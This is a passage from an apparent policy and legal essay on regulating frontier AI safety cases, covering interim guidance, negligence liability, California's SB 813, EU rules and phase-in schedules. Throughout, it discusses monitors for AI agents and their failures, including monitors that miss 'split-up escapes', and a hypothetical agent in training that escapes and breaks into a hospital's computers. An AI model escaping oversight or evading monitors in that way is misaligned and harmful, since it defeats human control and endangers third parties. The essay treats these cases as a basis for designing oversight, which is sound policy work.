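Guidance gives outsiders less influence than formal rule-making does. The AI Office can talk to the few frontier developers every week, while a university group with evidence against a widely used monitor may learn about new guidance only when it is published. Taking comments after publication helps if officials read them, but officials often have little reason to. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed major rules that agencies had issued before asking for comments. The agencies never responded to the comments on about a third of these rules.

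Courts also have less opportunity to correct mistakes. A company usually can't challenge non-binding guidance until the agency uses it in a decision. In 2018, for example, the EU's Court of Justice refused to review a Commission recommendation on online gambling because it was not meant to bind anyone. Few companies want to delay a training run to become the test case, and people who think the guidance is too weak may never have a decision to challenge.

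Pierce would probably accept less review. He admires a board of steamboat inspectors that Congress set up in 1852. No federal court could review the board's decisions, and within five years it took the necessary measures against boiler explosions. But the inspectors had quick and unmistakable evidence of failure when a boiler exploded. A regulator that wrongly accepted a weak monitor might not find out for a long time, so it has a greater need for outsiders who can make it explain its decisions.

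A new government can also reverse guidance as easily as the previous one issued it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, complains in *Restoring Good Guidance Practices* that President Biden revoked his predecessor's order on guidance on his first day in office. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced a memo on how federal agencies should use AI, which the Biden administration had issued about a year earlier. Such changes raise the chance of revision in the two-period model, but a revision that follows an election may not draw on anything people have learned.

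Slow rule-making therefore suits the parts of a safety case regime that should survive an election. A statute or formal rule could require developers to file an adequate safety case, answer reviewers' questions and prevent break-ins, since guidance can't create these duties. The agency could use guidance for details it expects to get wrong, such as how to test a monitor or how many failed escape attempts are enough evidence.

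### What an interim label should contain

OSHA's start-up limits have lasted more than half a century, and the disclaimer on the Environmental Protection Agency's guidance made no difference to how officials used it. To mean anything, an interim label has to include commitments that an outsider can check. For the informed-attacker test, it might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Legal duty | The Act requires an adequate safety case. Passing this test is one way to show that a monitor is adequate |
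| Evidence for the advice | A monitor that caught 99.5% of planted violations caught only 80% of informed attacks |
| What would prove it wrong | A monitor that passed the test misses a real escape |
| End date | 30 June 2028. After that, passing the test no longer counts in a developer's favour |
| Version | Version 3. It replaces version 2, which accepted planted violations |
| Runs covered | Those starting after 1 September 2027. Earlier runs may finish under version 2 unless the agency finds a danger |
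| Exceptions granted | One, for agents on machines with no outside connection |
| Comments | The agency answers every material comment before it issues version 4 |

An end date is safer in this guidance than in the mandate itself, because the duty to file an adequate safety case remains if the agency lets the guidance lapse. Developers would lose an accepted way to meet that duty, and officials would have to judge each monitor from scratch, so both have a reason to finish version 4.

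The agency could still renew the same text every two years without reconsidering it. To make this harder, the statute could require the agency to publish, with each renewal, how many monitors passed the test and what they later missed. Courts may use guidance as evidence in negligence cases, so the label should also warn that passing the test does not prove that a developer took reasonable care.

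## How interim guidance becomes the standard of care

A jury isn't bound by a warning that guidance is interim. Suppose that in 2029 an agent in training at Alder breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital cancels operations, and a patient harmed by the delay sues. The jury has to decide whether Alder met the standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable party in Alder's position. Few jurors know how a developer ought to test a monitor, so the patient's lawyers will look for a document that explains it. They will probably choose the agency's guidance, even if every page says "interim". By then, auditors, insurers and customers may have treated the test in the guidance as a minimum for years.

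### How advice hardens

The security standard for payment cards had no legal force when the big card companies published it in 2004. Banks wrote it into their contracts with shops, and approved assessors checked the larger shops every year. In 2009 Nevada passed a law that required businesses accepting cards to comply with the current version and protected compliant businesses from damages after most data thefts. Compliance didn't guarantee security, however. In September 2013 assessors certified the retailer Target as compliant, and before Christmas thieves had copied the details of about 40 million cards from its tills.

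The nearest equivalent in AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023 as a voluntary "living document". NIST planned to review it formally by 2028. The framework explains how to identify, measure and manage risks, but lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has since drawn on the framework to write its own standard, and sells insurance to companies whose AI agents pass an audit against that standard.

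Investors may add to the pressure. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) covers two state laws that set rules for auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. The article, written by lawyers, nevertheless advises investors to ask further questions if a company has no record of an audit. A company that wants to raise money may therefore decide that it needs one.

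Companies also follow guidance to stay on good terms with the agency, long before anyone sues them. Once most developers run the informed-attacker test, it becomes industry custom, which carries weight in court independently of the guidance.

### What a court does with custom, statutes and guidance

To win a negligence case, the patient has to prove that Alder owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, expressed the test of reasonable care as a formula in 1947. Under it, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm it would have prevented multiplied by the size of that harm.

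Hand had already decided the leading case on custom, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed the forecasts that had sent other tugs into harbour. Hand held that the tugs were unseaworthy, even though many tug owners didn't supply radios at the time. He reasoned that an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device, so the courts must ultimately decide what care requires. If all the leading developers relied on a single monitor, Alder could cite this in its defence, but a court could still find that a careful developer would have used two.

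The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the case law, doesn't bind judges, but they often follow it. It has one rule for custom and another for statutes and regulations. Guidance fits neither category, so courts usually treat it much like custom, and an expert witness typically explains it to the jury.

| Source of the standard | If the company falls short | If the company complies |
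|---|---|---|
| Industry custom | Evidence of negligence | Evidence of care, but not conclusive |
| Statute or regulation | Negligence, if the rule aimed to protect this kind of victim from this kind of accident and the company has no excuse | Evidence of care, but not conclusive |
| Non-binding guidance | Usually evidence of negligence | Usually evidence of care, but not conclusive |

Guidance formally has only modest force, but it counts for more as evidence when there is little other evidence to weigh against it. Custom can compete with a guideline in a field with thousands of practitioners, but in a field with six, the agency's document may be the only written account of good practice that no party to the lawsuit produced.

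### Clinical guidelines in malpractice cases

Medicine has many guidelines and many lawsuits, so it provides the best evidence of how litigants use guidelines. Andrew Hyams and colleagues (1995), in *Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation*, reviewed 259 claims from the files of two malpractice insurers. Guidelines played a part in only 17 of them. Patients' lawyers used them against the doctor in 12 cases, and doctors used them in their defence in four. The researchers also surveyed malpractice lawyers, and the 578 who replied reported that guidelines were used against doctors more than twice as often as for them.

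These figures probably overstate the danger to doctors. A lawyer who learns that the doctor followed a guideline may turn the patient away, and the insurer then never records a claim. Some of the lawyers in the survey had done this. The claims also date from a time when guidelines were much less common.

Michelle Mello, a scholar of health law, questioned in *Of Swords and Shields* (2001) whether guidelines belong in malpractice cases as proof of the standard of care. Courts have traditionally asked what competent doctors customarily do, whereas a guideline often describes what its drafters think doctors should do. A court that relies on a guideline most doctors haven't adopted therefore holds them to a standard the profession didn't follow. The same could happen with the informed-attacker test in its first year. This is less of a problem under Hand's approach, because a court may demand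 more than custom, but it should then ask whether the test is worth its cost instead of assuming so.

There is fairly good evidence that legal standards change what doctors do. Some American states used to judge doctors by local practice and later switched to a national standard. Michael Frakes (2013) compared how often doctors performed various procedures before and after the switch, and estimated that the gap between a state's rates and the national rates shrank by 30% to 50%. A safety rule with a similar effect could lead less careful developers to improve, but it could also lead more careful ones to do only what the law expects.

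However, guidance can become the standard of care and still be revised. In 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted standards for monitoring patients during operations, and some insurers offered discounts to doctors who followed them. The first version only encouraged the use of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. A few years later the society made them standard. It could do so with little resistance because use of the devices was already spreading and the society could revise its own standards.

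States have also experimented with safe harbours, which protect anyone who complies. In the 1990s Maine let doctors in four specialties use state-approved guidelines as a defence, and barred patients from citing the same guidelines against them. Hardly any doctors invoked the defence. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed 266 Oregon malpractice claims and concluded that a safe harbour would have changed the result in about 1% of them. In most claims, no guideline settled the disputed question. A safe harbour for AI could matter much more, because a test of monitors would address the exact question disputed in Alder's case.

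### Legal protection for following NIST

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by automated systems, was the most ambitious attempt to reward companies for following the NIST framework. Byte Back (2024) describes two protections in the Act. A company that met the Act's own requirements, such as disclosure, gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, which the state would have had to disprove. A company that had broken the Act could still escape liability by proving an affirmative defence.

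To use that defence, a company had to find its violation, for instance through red-teaming, correct it, and otherwise follow a recognised risk framework. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, the Act named the "latest version" of NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the attorney general could designate other frameworks. The defence applied to the attorney general's enforcement cases, so it would not have defeated an injured person's negligence claim.

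Colorado abandoned this approach in May 2026, when the legislature replaced the duties of care and risk management with duties to notify and explain (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The attorney general had already agreed not to enforce the old Act while x.AI challenged it in court, so the NIST defence seems never to have been tested. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly), is due to apply from 1 January 2027. It contains no NIST defence, and complying with it does not excuse a breach of any other law.

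Texas still has such a defence. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, regulates the use of AI and sets civil penalties. A company can avoid liability under the Act if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile, which supplements the main framework, or with another recognised framework. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so this defence doesn't affect ordinary negligence claims either.

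These laws still affect such claims indirectly. An expert witness for Alder could say that a state legislature considered the framework good enough to excuse a violation. An expert for the patient could reply that Alder didn't even follow the framework. Neither would have to mention that NIST's framework doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, which is what a safety case has to argue about.

### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

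Other proposals would protect developers from injured people's claims as well. In early 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball suggested that developers who accept oversight by a private body should be protected from tort suits, which are claims for harm caused by negligence or other wrongs. That June, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a federal bill to shield developers from some claims over professionals' use of their products if the developers published certain technical documents about their models.

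California's SB 813 began as a bargain of the first kind. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original bill would have had the attorney general approve private certifiers, which would check that developers exercised "heightened care". If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a complete defence except against claims of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

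The committee's staff objected that immunity weakens the incentive to take care and leaves victims to bear losses they didn't cause. Supporters could answer that a certifier who insists on heightened care may achieve more than the distant threat of a lawsuit, but that depends on the certifier keeping its methods current. Under the bill, a certifier's approval would have expired after three years, and the attorney general could have revoked it earlier if technology had made the certifier's methods obsolete. But the defence depended on whether the model had a certificate when the injury happened, so people injured before a revocation would have lost their cases even if the certifier's test was already obsolete.

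Legislators weakened the protection in stages. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that an amendment turned the complete defence into a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Later drafts dropped the presumption. The final law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself create liability, and developers do not have to get an audit.

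Mondaq's lawyers find the wording on audits unclear but think courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could just as easily hurt the company, though. A companion law, AB 1405, requires audit reports to describe the audit's limits and the steps needed to fix any deficiencies, and auditors must keep the reports for at least ten years. If Alder's report listed split-up escapes as an unsolved problem, the patient's lawyers could use it against the company.

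The legislature also removed provisions worth keeping from a summer 2026 draft. That draft, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), distinguished minimum standards from advanced ones. A commission would have published each standard with the dates of its adoption and latest revision, and reviewed it at least once a year. The final law requires a state agency to review its criteria for auditors "regularly" and doesn't mention dates.

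### Floors, safe harbours and the next safeguard

The versions of SB 813 lie on a scale between a floor and a safe harbour. Guidance is a floor if falling short of it is evidence of fault but complying with it doesn't settle the case. It is a safe harbour if compliance settles the case in the developer's favour. The difference matters most to a developer that already complies and is deciding whether to do more.

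Say Alder has three options for a year of training runs. It can skip the informed-attacker test, pass the test at a cost of $2 million, or pass it and spend another $3 million on a second monitor that the guidance doesn't mention. The chance of an escape that does $500 million of harm is 4%, 2% and 1% respectively. Adding the expected harm to the cost of the safeguards gives $20 million, $12 million and $10 million, so society does best with the second monitor. Hand's formula gives the same result, because the second monitor costs $3 million and reduces expected harm by $5 million.

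Alder's own costs depend on the chance that a court holds it liable after an escape. Assume this chance is 90% under every rule if Alder skipped the test. If Alder passed the test, the chance is 50% where compliance is only evidence of care, 25% where it creates a presumption of care, and zero where it provides a safe harbour. If Alder also had the second monitor, the chances are 20%, 10% and zero.

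| Effect of passing the test | Closest version of SB 813 | Cost to Alder: skip the test | Pass the test | Pass and add a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | Final law | $18m | $7m | **$6m** |
| Presumption of care | Amended bill | $18m | **$4.5m** | $5.5m |
| Complete defence | Original bill | $18m | **$2m** | $5m |

All three rules give Alder a strong reason to run the test, and the safe harbour gives the strongest. But only the first rule makes the second monitor worthwhile for Alder. Even a presumption that the patient can rebut is enough to make Alder do no more than follow the guidance.

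A floor can also turn into something like a safe harbour without any change in the law. If juries trusted the guidance so much that, once Alder had passed the test, they held it liable in fewer than 40% of cases, Alder would save money by doing without the monitor. This is a reason to worry about how juries use guidance, whatever rule the *Restatement* sets out.

The example makes liability look more effective than it is, because it assumes that Alder can pay $500 million and that the victims can prove what happened. A company can't pay more than it is worth, so for the largest catastrophes the threat of a lawsuit adds little to its incentive to take care. Insurance with a high limit would help, but insurers may refuse to sell it.

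Liability also affects what developers write down. Suppose a Birch engineer discovers that a monitor can pass the test and still miss split-up escapes. The regulator needs to hear about this, because the finding should lead to version 4. But a memo about the flaw would prove that Birch knew of it, so Birch's lawyers may prefer that nobody write one. American evidence rules generally stop a victim from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, but they don't protect a memo written beforehand.

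Congress dealt with a similar problem in aviation. Victims' lawyers can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident in a damages suit, although they can generally use the facts its investigators collected. A safety case regime could treat peer reviewers' conclusions the same way. The patient could still prove that the monitor failed, and Birch would have less to fear from a frank review.

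### Liability without fault in the EU

Under the revised EU Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care. The directive explicitly covers software, including AI. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

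Standards still matter because courts consider the relevant safety requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If it breached a mandatory requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court presumes that it was defective, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise. Falling short of a voluntary document such as the Code of Practice should not trigger this presumption by itself.

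Complying with the Code doesn't guarantee protection from liability either. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that legal requirements caused the defect, but a company that chose its safeguards freely could hardly do so. A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, although member states can restrict this defence. For software the manufacturer still controls, that knowledge includes what was learned after release, and the manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update. The directive therefore gives developers a reason to keep improving their safeguards even if nobody revises the guidance.

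Courts can order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant presents a plausible case, and if the company refuses, they presume that its product was defective. A safety case would be an obvious document to request.

The directive would help little if a model escaped during training. Only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face could not have used it, and a developer can argue that it never placed the escaped model on the market. The European Commission also proposed another directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but abandoned it in 2025. Victims of such an escape would mostly have to rely on national negligence law.

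### Keeping the guidance provisional

Dating each version of the guidance is the easiest remedy. A court should judge Alder by what a careful developer would have known when Alder made its decisions, so the jury needs to know which version applied at the time. Even with dates, the patient's lawyer may produce a draft of version 4 and argue that Alder had fair warning. That argument is legitimate if the draft reported a real flaw, but weak if it only suggested an idea.

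Disclaimers do little to keep interim guidance from becoming the standard of care. Medical societies routinely state that their guidelines don't define the standard of care, and lawyers on both sides cite them anyway. SB 813 requires California's agency to post a notice that its criteria don't amount to an endorsement of any AI system. The notice may keep companies from advertising state approval, but it doesn't help a jury decide how much weight an audit deserves. A statute could give a disclaimer force by barring guidance from court, as Maine did when it stopped patients from introducing medical guidelines as evidence, but the jury would then lose some of the best available information. It would be better for the judge to explain that the agency wrote the test as a first attempt and expected to find mistakes in it.

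Legislators who want a safe harbour can make it expire unless companies keep their compliance up to date. Ohio gives companies a defence against some claims over data breaches if they follow a recognised security framework. When the framework's publisher revises it, companies have a year to adopt the new version or they lose the defence. Washington State's law on payment cards counts a company as compliant only if an assessor has checked it within the year before the breach.

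Both approaches need somebody to revise the document. NIST gave itself until 2028 to review its AI framework, so the first version could have remained the "latest version" for several years. A state that ties its legal standard to future versions also lets an agency it doesn't control change that standard. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. That instruction wasn't based on evidence about which practices prevent harm.

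Colorado's new law has a better kind of expiry, because if legislators do nothing, companies lose a protection but still have the same duties. Until 1 January 2030, if the attorney general thinks a company can still correct a violation, the company gets 60 days to do so before the state sues. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on how many companies received this chance and how many failed to use it, so legislators should have two reports before the protection expires.

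The most demanding remedy ties the duty to current best practice, as the Code's state-of-the-art clause does. Negligence law already works roughly like this, since Hand's tug owners were at fault for lacking a device that no rule required. But after an escape, the safeguard that would have stopped it looks obvious in hindsight, and a jury may forget that many others looked equally promising beforehand. A developer also can't easily plan for a standard that it will learn about only at trial.

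A statute could combine the two by treating failure of the current test as evidence of fault. Passing would be evidence of care unless the developer knew, or would have found out through reasonable checks, that the test missed a serious danger. Without the reference to reasonable checks, developers would be legally safest if they didn't look for such dangers. Developers would also need to know how long they could rely on the old test after an agency replaced it.

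## Phase-in schedules and requirements that tighten in stages

When legislators or agencies replace a rule, they often phase in the new one, applying it in stages so that companies have time to adjust. Phasing in a safety case mandate could also give officials time to learn how to read safety cases before they have to approve or reject any.

A schedule can cover some developers before others, for instance starting with those that build the most capable models. It can introduce duties one at a time, so that developers report incidents in the first year and file safety cases from the second. It can tighten a duty over time, for example by raising the share of informed attacks that a monitor has to catch from 95% to 99%. Or it can delay enforcement, so that developers owe a duty from the start but face fines only later.

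The schedule also needs a trigger for each new stage. A date is the easiest to plan for, but models may be far more capable by then than anyone expected. A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely, although the developer usually runs the tests that show whether a model has crossed it. Computing power and revenue are easier to check but are weaker measures of danger. Legislators can also delay a stage until technical standards exist and enough reviewers are in place. This spares companies from requirements that nobody can yet explain to them, but it gives opponents of the stage a reason to work slowly on the standards.

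### Taking the lead out of petrol

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to stop engines from knocking. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started to restrict it in the 1970s, at first because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars, and later because of growing evidence that it damaged children's brains. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, set out the steps:

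| From | Limit, in grams of lead per gallon | What the limit covered |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5, or 0.8 for the first year if a refinery made more unleaded petrol | Average over all petrol; small refineries had limits from 0.8 to 2.65 |
| November 1982 | 1.1 | Leaded petrol only; very small refineries kept looser limits |
| July 1983 | 1.1 | Leaded petrol from every refinery |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | The same |
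| January 1986 | 0.1 | The same |
| January 1996 | Ban | All petrol for motor vehicles |

The 1982 limit used a different measure from the first one, which is why it looks looser. The first limit was an average that included unleaded petrol, so a limit of 0.5 grams per gallon allowed 1 gram in each leaded gallon if half of a refinery's output was unleaded, and 2 grams if three-quarters was. This was a good way to get refiners to make unleaded petrol for the new cars. Once they were making plenty of it, the agency limited the lead in leaded petrol directly.

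From late 1982, refineries could also trade lead allowances. Suppose two refineries each made 100 million gallons of leaded petrol in a quarter when the limit was 1.1 grams of lead per gallon. If one used 0.9 grams per gallon and the other used 1.3, the second could comply by buying 20 million grams of allowances from the first. In 1985 the agency let refineries bank allowances as well. A refinery that used 0.3 grams per gallon when the limit was 0.5 could save the other 0.2 and use it over the next two years, when the limit was 0.1.

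Refiners banked 10.6 billion grams, more than the agency had predicted. Newell and Rogers estimate that trading and banking saved hundreds of millions of dollars, though the estimate for trading relies on anecdotal prices because the agency never collected full price data. They estimate that the benefits of the whole phase-down were about ten times its costs. According to EPA figures, the lead in American petrol fell from about 200,000 tons in 1973 to less than 2,000 tons in 1995. Much of this would have happened anyway as drivers replaced old cars, but between 1979 and 1988 the limits on refineries accounted for about 36% of the reduction, or more than half a million tons.

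The schedule nearly collapsed halfway through, in 1981, when the Reagan administration announced a review that was widely expected to loosen the lead limits. Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, describes the surprise when many refiners that had opposed lead rules for decades came out against loosening them. According to Newell and Rogers, several large refiners had already paid for equipment that removed more lead than the rules required, and they wanted their smaller competitors to lose their exemptions. The first stage had therefore created companies with an interest in the second. For the same reason, an AI developer that had already built a second monitor might support a rule requiring one, though it might also resist a later rule that favoured something better.

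The agency also learned from the early stages how far it could lower the limit. In its analysis between 1983 and 1985, it found that a limit of 0.1 was feasible, partly because large refiners already had the technology to go below the existing limit. It had been considering 1988 for the new limit and brought the date forward to 1986.

Enforcement went less well. The agency expected reports from about 250 refineries, but because the limit was a ratio, a service station could also earn allowances by diluting leaded petrol with alcohol. Within a few years about 600 of these blenders were reporting too, often with errors. Some sellers claimed allowances for petrol they had never made, and these false allowances could be resold several times before anyone noticed.

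AI developers probably couldn't trade safety in this way, because nobody can yet measure the chance of an escape well enough to put a price on it. With lead, officials could check a refinery's use against the sales records of the firms that supplied the additive. If the chance of an escape could be measured as reliably, a developer with excellent containment could in principle sell its surplus to one with poor containment, since small risks add up across companies.

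The looser lead limits for small refineries don't carry over well to AI either. A small refinery sold little petrol, so its extra lead did limited harm, but a small company with enough computing power could train a dangerous model. An AI schedule should therefore phase in coverage according to what a model can do rather than the size of the company.

### Basel III

Banking rules show how slow a phase-in can be. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, where central banks and regulators from the main economies agree common rules, decided that banks should fund more of their lending with shareholders' money. Its 2010 agreement, Basel III, raised the minimum from 2% of a bank's risk-weighted assets to 3.5% in 2013 and 4.5% in 2015, then added a buffer of 2.5% in four yearly steps from 2016 to 2019. The long schedule let banks build up capital from profits instead of cutting their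 lending.

One part of the Basel III timetable resembles a filing stage for safety cases. The Basel Committee introduced the leverage ratio, a new measure that compares a bank's capital with its total exposures without weighting them by risk. Banks had to report it to supervisors from 2013, publish it from 2015, and meet a minimum only from 2018. This let supervisors see how the measure affected real banks before any bank had to meet the minimum.

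The Committee also compared banks much as a reviewer might compare Alder and Birch. Large banks may use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans, which determines how much capital they need. In 2013 the Committee published a study in which 32 banks applied their models to the same hypothetical borrowers. The differences in their estimates could move a bank's reported capital ratio from 10% to as little as 8% or as much as 12%.

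Regulators took more than four years to agree on a remedy. In December 2017 they settled on a floor, under which a bank's own models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. The floor was due to start in 2022 and reach its full level in 2027, but the Committee postponed both dates by a year when the pandemic began. The EU started in 2025 and won't reach the full level until 2030. In January 2025 Britain postponed its start to 2027 to see what the United States would do first. The EU gave a similar reason for delaying its rules on banks' trading. Each government had grounds for waiting, but the combined delays have left a known flaw partly uncorrected for well over a decade. Governments that worry about losing AI companies to one another could easily delay their requirements in the same way.

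### The dates in today's AI rules

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. American states and the White House have also set staged dates.

| Date | What begins | What this stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties on new general-purpose models | Duties |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Duties |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models | Enforcement |
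| 31 December 2026 | First White House Accord milestones | Duties, all voluntary |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act; Colorado's new AI law | Duties |
| 31 January 2027 | Second Accord milestones | Duties, all voluntary |
| 2 August 2027 | EU duties on general-purpose models released before August 2025 | Who is covered |
| 2 December 2027 | EU duties on high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) | Duties |
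| 2028 | Independent audits under SB 315, another state measure | Duties |
| 2 August 2028 | EU duties on high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) | Duties |

Each stage begins on a set date, but none requires a frontier developer to produce more evidence that a model is safe. The lead phase-down relied mainly on stages that tightened its requirements.

The extra time for older general-purpose models matters less than it seems, because developers replace their best models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to qualify for the longer deadline. The grace year before enforcement was more useful, because informal dealings with companies helped the AI Office learn what it would later have to require.

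The Accord's timetable is much shorter. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates the White House and the six signatories announced in early December. By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its independent board committee meet.

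These are sensible first steps, and outsiders will be able to see whether the companies have taken most of them. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing an audit, so the companies could meet every milestone before anyone has tested a control. The milestones may also come too late to tell the government much before its own task force reports. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the federal task force, announced on 4 October, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, so its report is due about 1 February, a day after the second set of milestones. The dates also apply only to the six companies. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the signing but did not sign.

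### How the EU postponed its high-risk rules

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. A European Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but in November the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules and some smaller duties. It did not propose changing the dates for general-purpose models.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) explains the delay. Member states were late in naming enforcement authorities, and the technical standards and official guidance were not ready. Companies would therefore have had to spend more to comply with duties that nobody had spelled out. Companies had lobbied for the delay, but these problems were also real reasons for it.

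The legislators gave much the same reasons in the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They also argue in its introduction that experience with the parts of the Act already in force can inform the parts still to come. This is the best reason for a phase-in. But the experience they cite is mostly about late standards and higher costs than expected. The high-risk duties had never applied, so nobody could know whether they prevented harm. The Commission held several consultations, one of which drew 513 responses, but prepared no impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

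The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to its confirmation that the necessary standards and tools were available, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026). Companies would then have had six months to prepare for the rules on high-risk uses and a year for the rules on products. Without that confirmation, the rules would still have started on final dates, the first of which was 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

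The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026) gives the Parliament's aims as predictability and legal certainty, which companies need in order to hire staff and plan products. But the legislators chose the latest start dates in the Commission's version. If the standards had been ready at the end of 2026, that version could have started the rules on high-risk uses in the middle of 2027. Under the law as passed, they can't start before December 2027.

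The fixed dates don't guarantee that the rules will start on time, either. Under the Omnibus, the Commission should have standards and guidance in place "in due time", but faces no consequence if it doesn't. If the standards and guidance are late again in the autumn of 2027, legislators will face the same choice as before.

The old date put negotiators under a lot of pressure. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* pointed out that without a deal by 2 August 2026, the original timetable would apply, probably before the standards existed. Still, a dispute over AI in regulated products delayed the agreement, which Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says people had expected in late April. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. It largely moved machinery out of the AI Act and into its own regulation, which has to adopt equivalent requirements by August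 2028. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes this exemption to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, though a wiki is weak evidence for that. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

It also lets companies keep selling older high-risk systems under the old rules. A company that has lawfully sold one unit before the new duties apply may keep selling the same type and model until it significantly changes the design. That works tolerably for a medical device, but it would lead to repeated arguments over frontier models, because every training run changes the model and nobody has defined which changes are significant. A safety case mandate should instead tie each stage to the date a training run begins.

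### A staged safety case duty

A safety case mandate could at first require developers only to file a safety case. In the second stage they would also have to answer questions, and in the third they would have to meet a threshold. The stage lengths below are guesses.

| Stage | What developers do | What officials can do | What officials must learn before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| File, for six months | Submit a safety case before each frontier training run | Penalise missing or false filings, but not weak arguments | Which claims most cases depend on, and whether the evidence for them is comparable |
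| File and answer, for a year | Also reply in writing to reviewers' questions | Insist on an answer and publish unresolved objections, without secrets | Whether reviewers can find flaws, and whether a test result predicts anything |
| Meet a threshold | Show, for example, that a monitor catches 99% of informed attacks | Refuse a run | Whether the threshold still works, which is a matter for later revisions |

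If six developers each started a run every two weeks, the first stage would produce 78 safety cases. That should be enough to show whether most cases rely on a monitor and whether developers test their monitors in similar ways. If the cases were boilerplate reassurance, more time alone would not help much, so the agency should prescribe a few claims that every case has to address and repeat the stage for three months.

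The second stage has to test the reviewers as well as the developers. The agency could give the reviewers 20 sample safety cases, each with a deliberate flaw, such as a sandbox test that left out the most capable agent. If the reviewers found 18 of the flaws, that would be fairly good evidence of competence, because a team that could find only 70% would do that well less than one time in 25. But the test would only cover flaws that somebody had thought to insert.

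Finding flaws also takes time. If questioning a case took one reviewer four weeks, questioning all 78 cases every six months would occupy 12 reviewers full time. An agency with four reviewers could question a third of the cases, chosen at random so that no developer could predict which ones.

The agency also needs to know whether monitors that meet its proposed threshold work better than those that don't. After developers have filed their test results, outsiders could attack the same monitors with methods the developers hadn't seen. If monitors that caught 99% in the first test did no better in the second than those that caught 90%, the agency would have no basis for setting the threshold at 99%. Enforcing it would be worse than having no threshold, because developers would spend money on passing the test and courts might take a pass as proof of care.

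Suppose the second stage ends and the agency still can't tell a strong safety case from a weak one. If the law makes the next stage wait until the agency is ready, developers may keep filing documents for years with no consequences, and those with weak cases will have little reason to help the agency improve. If the law sets only a date, officials will have to approve and refuse runs on grounds they can't defend. The legislature could instead fix a date and name a fallback in case the agency isn't ready. On that date, an independent evaluator would publish its view of whether the agency had passed the tests above. If it hadn't, a cruder rule would apply, such as two independent monitors for every run and no live internet access during training.

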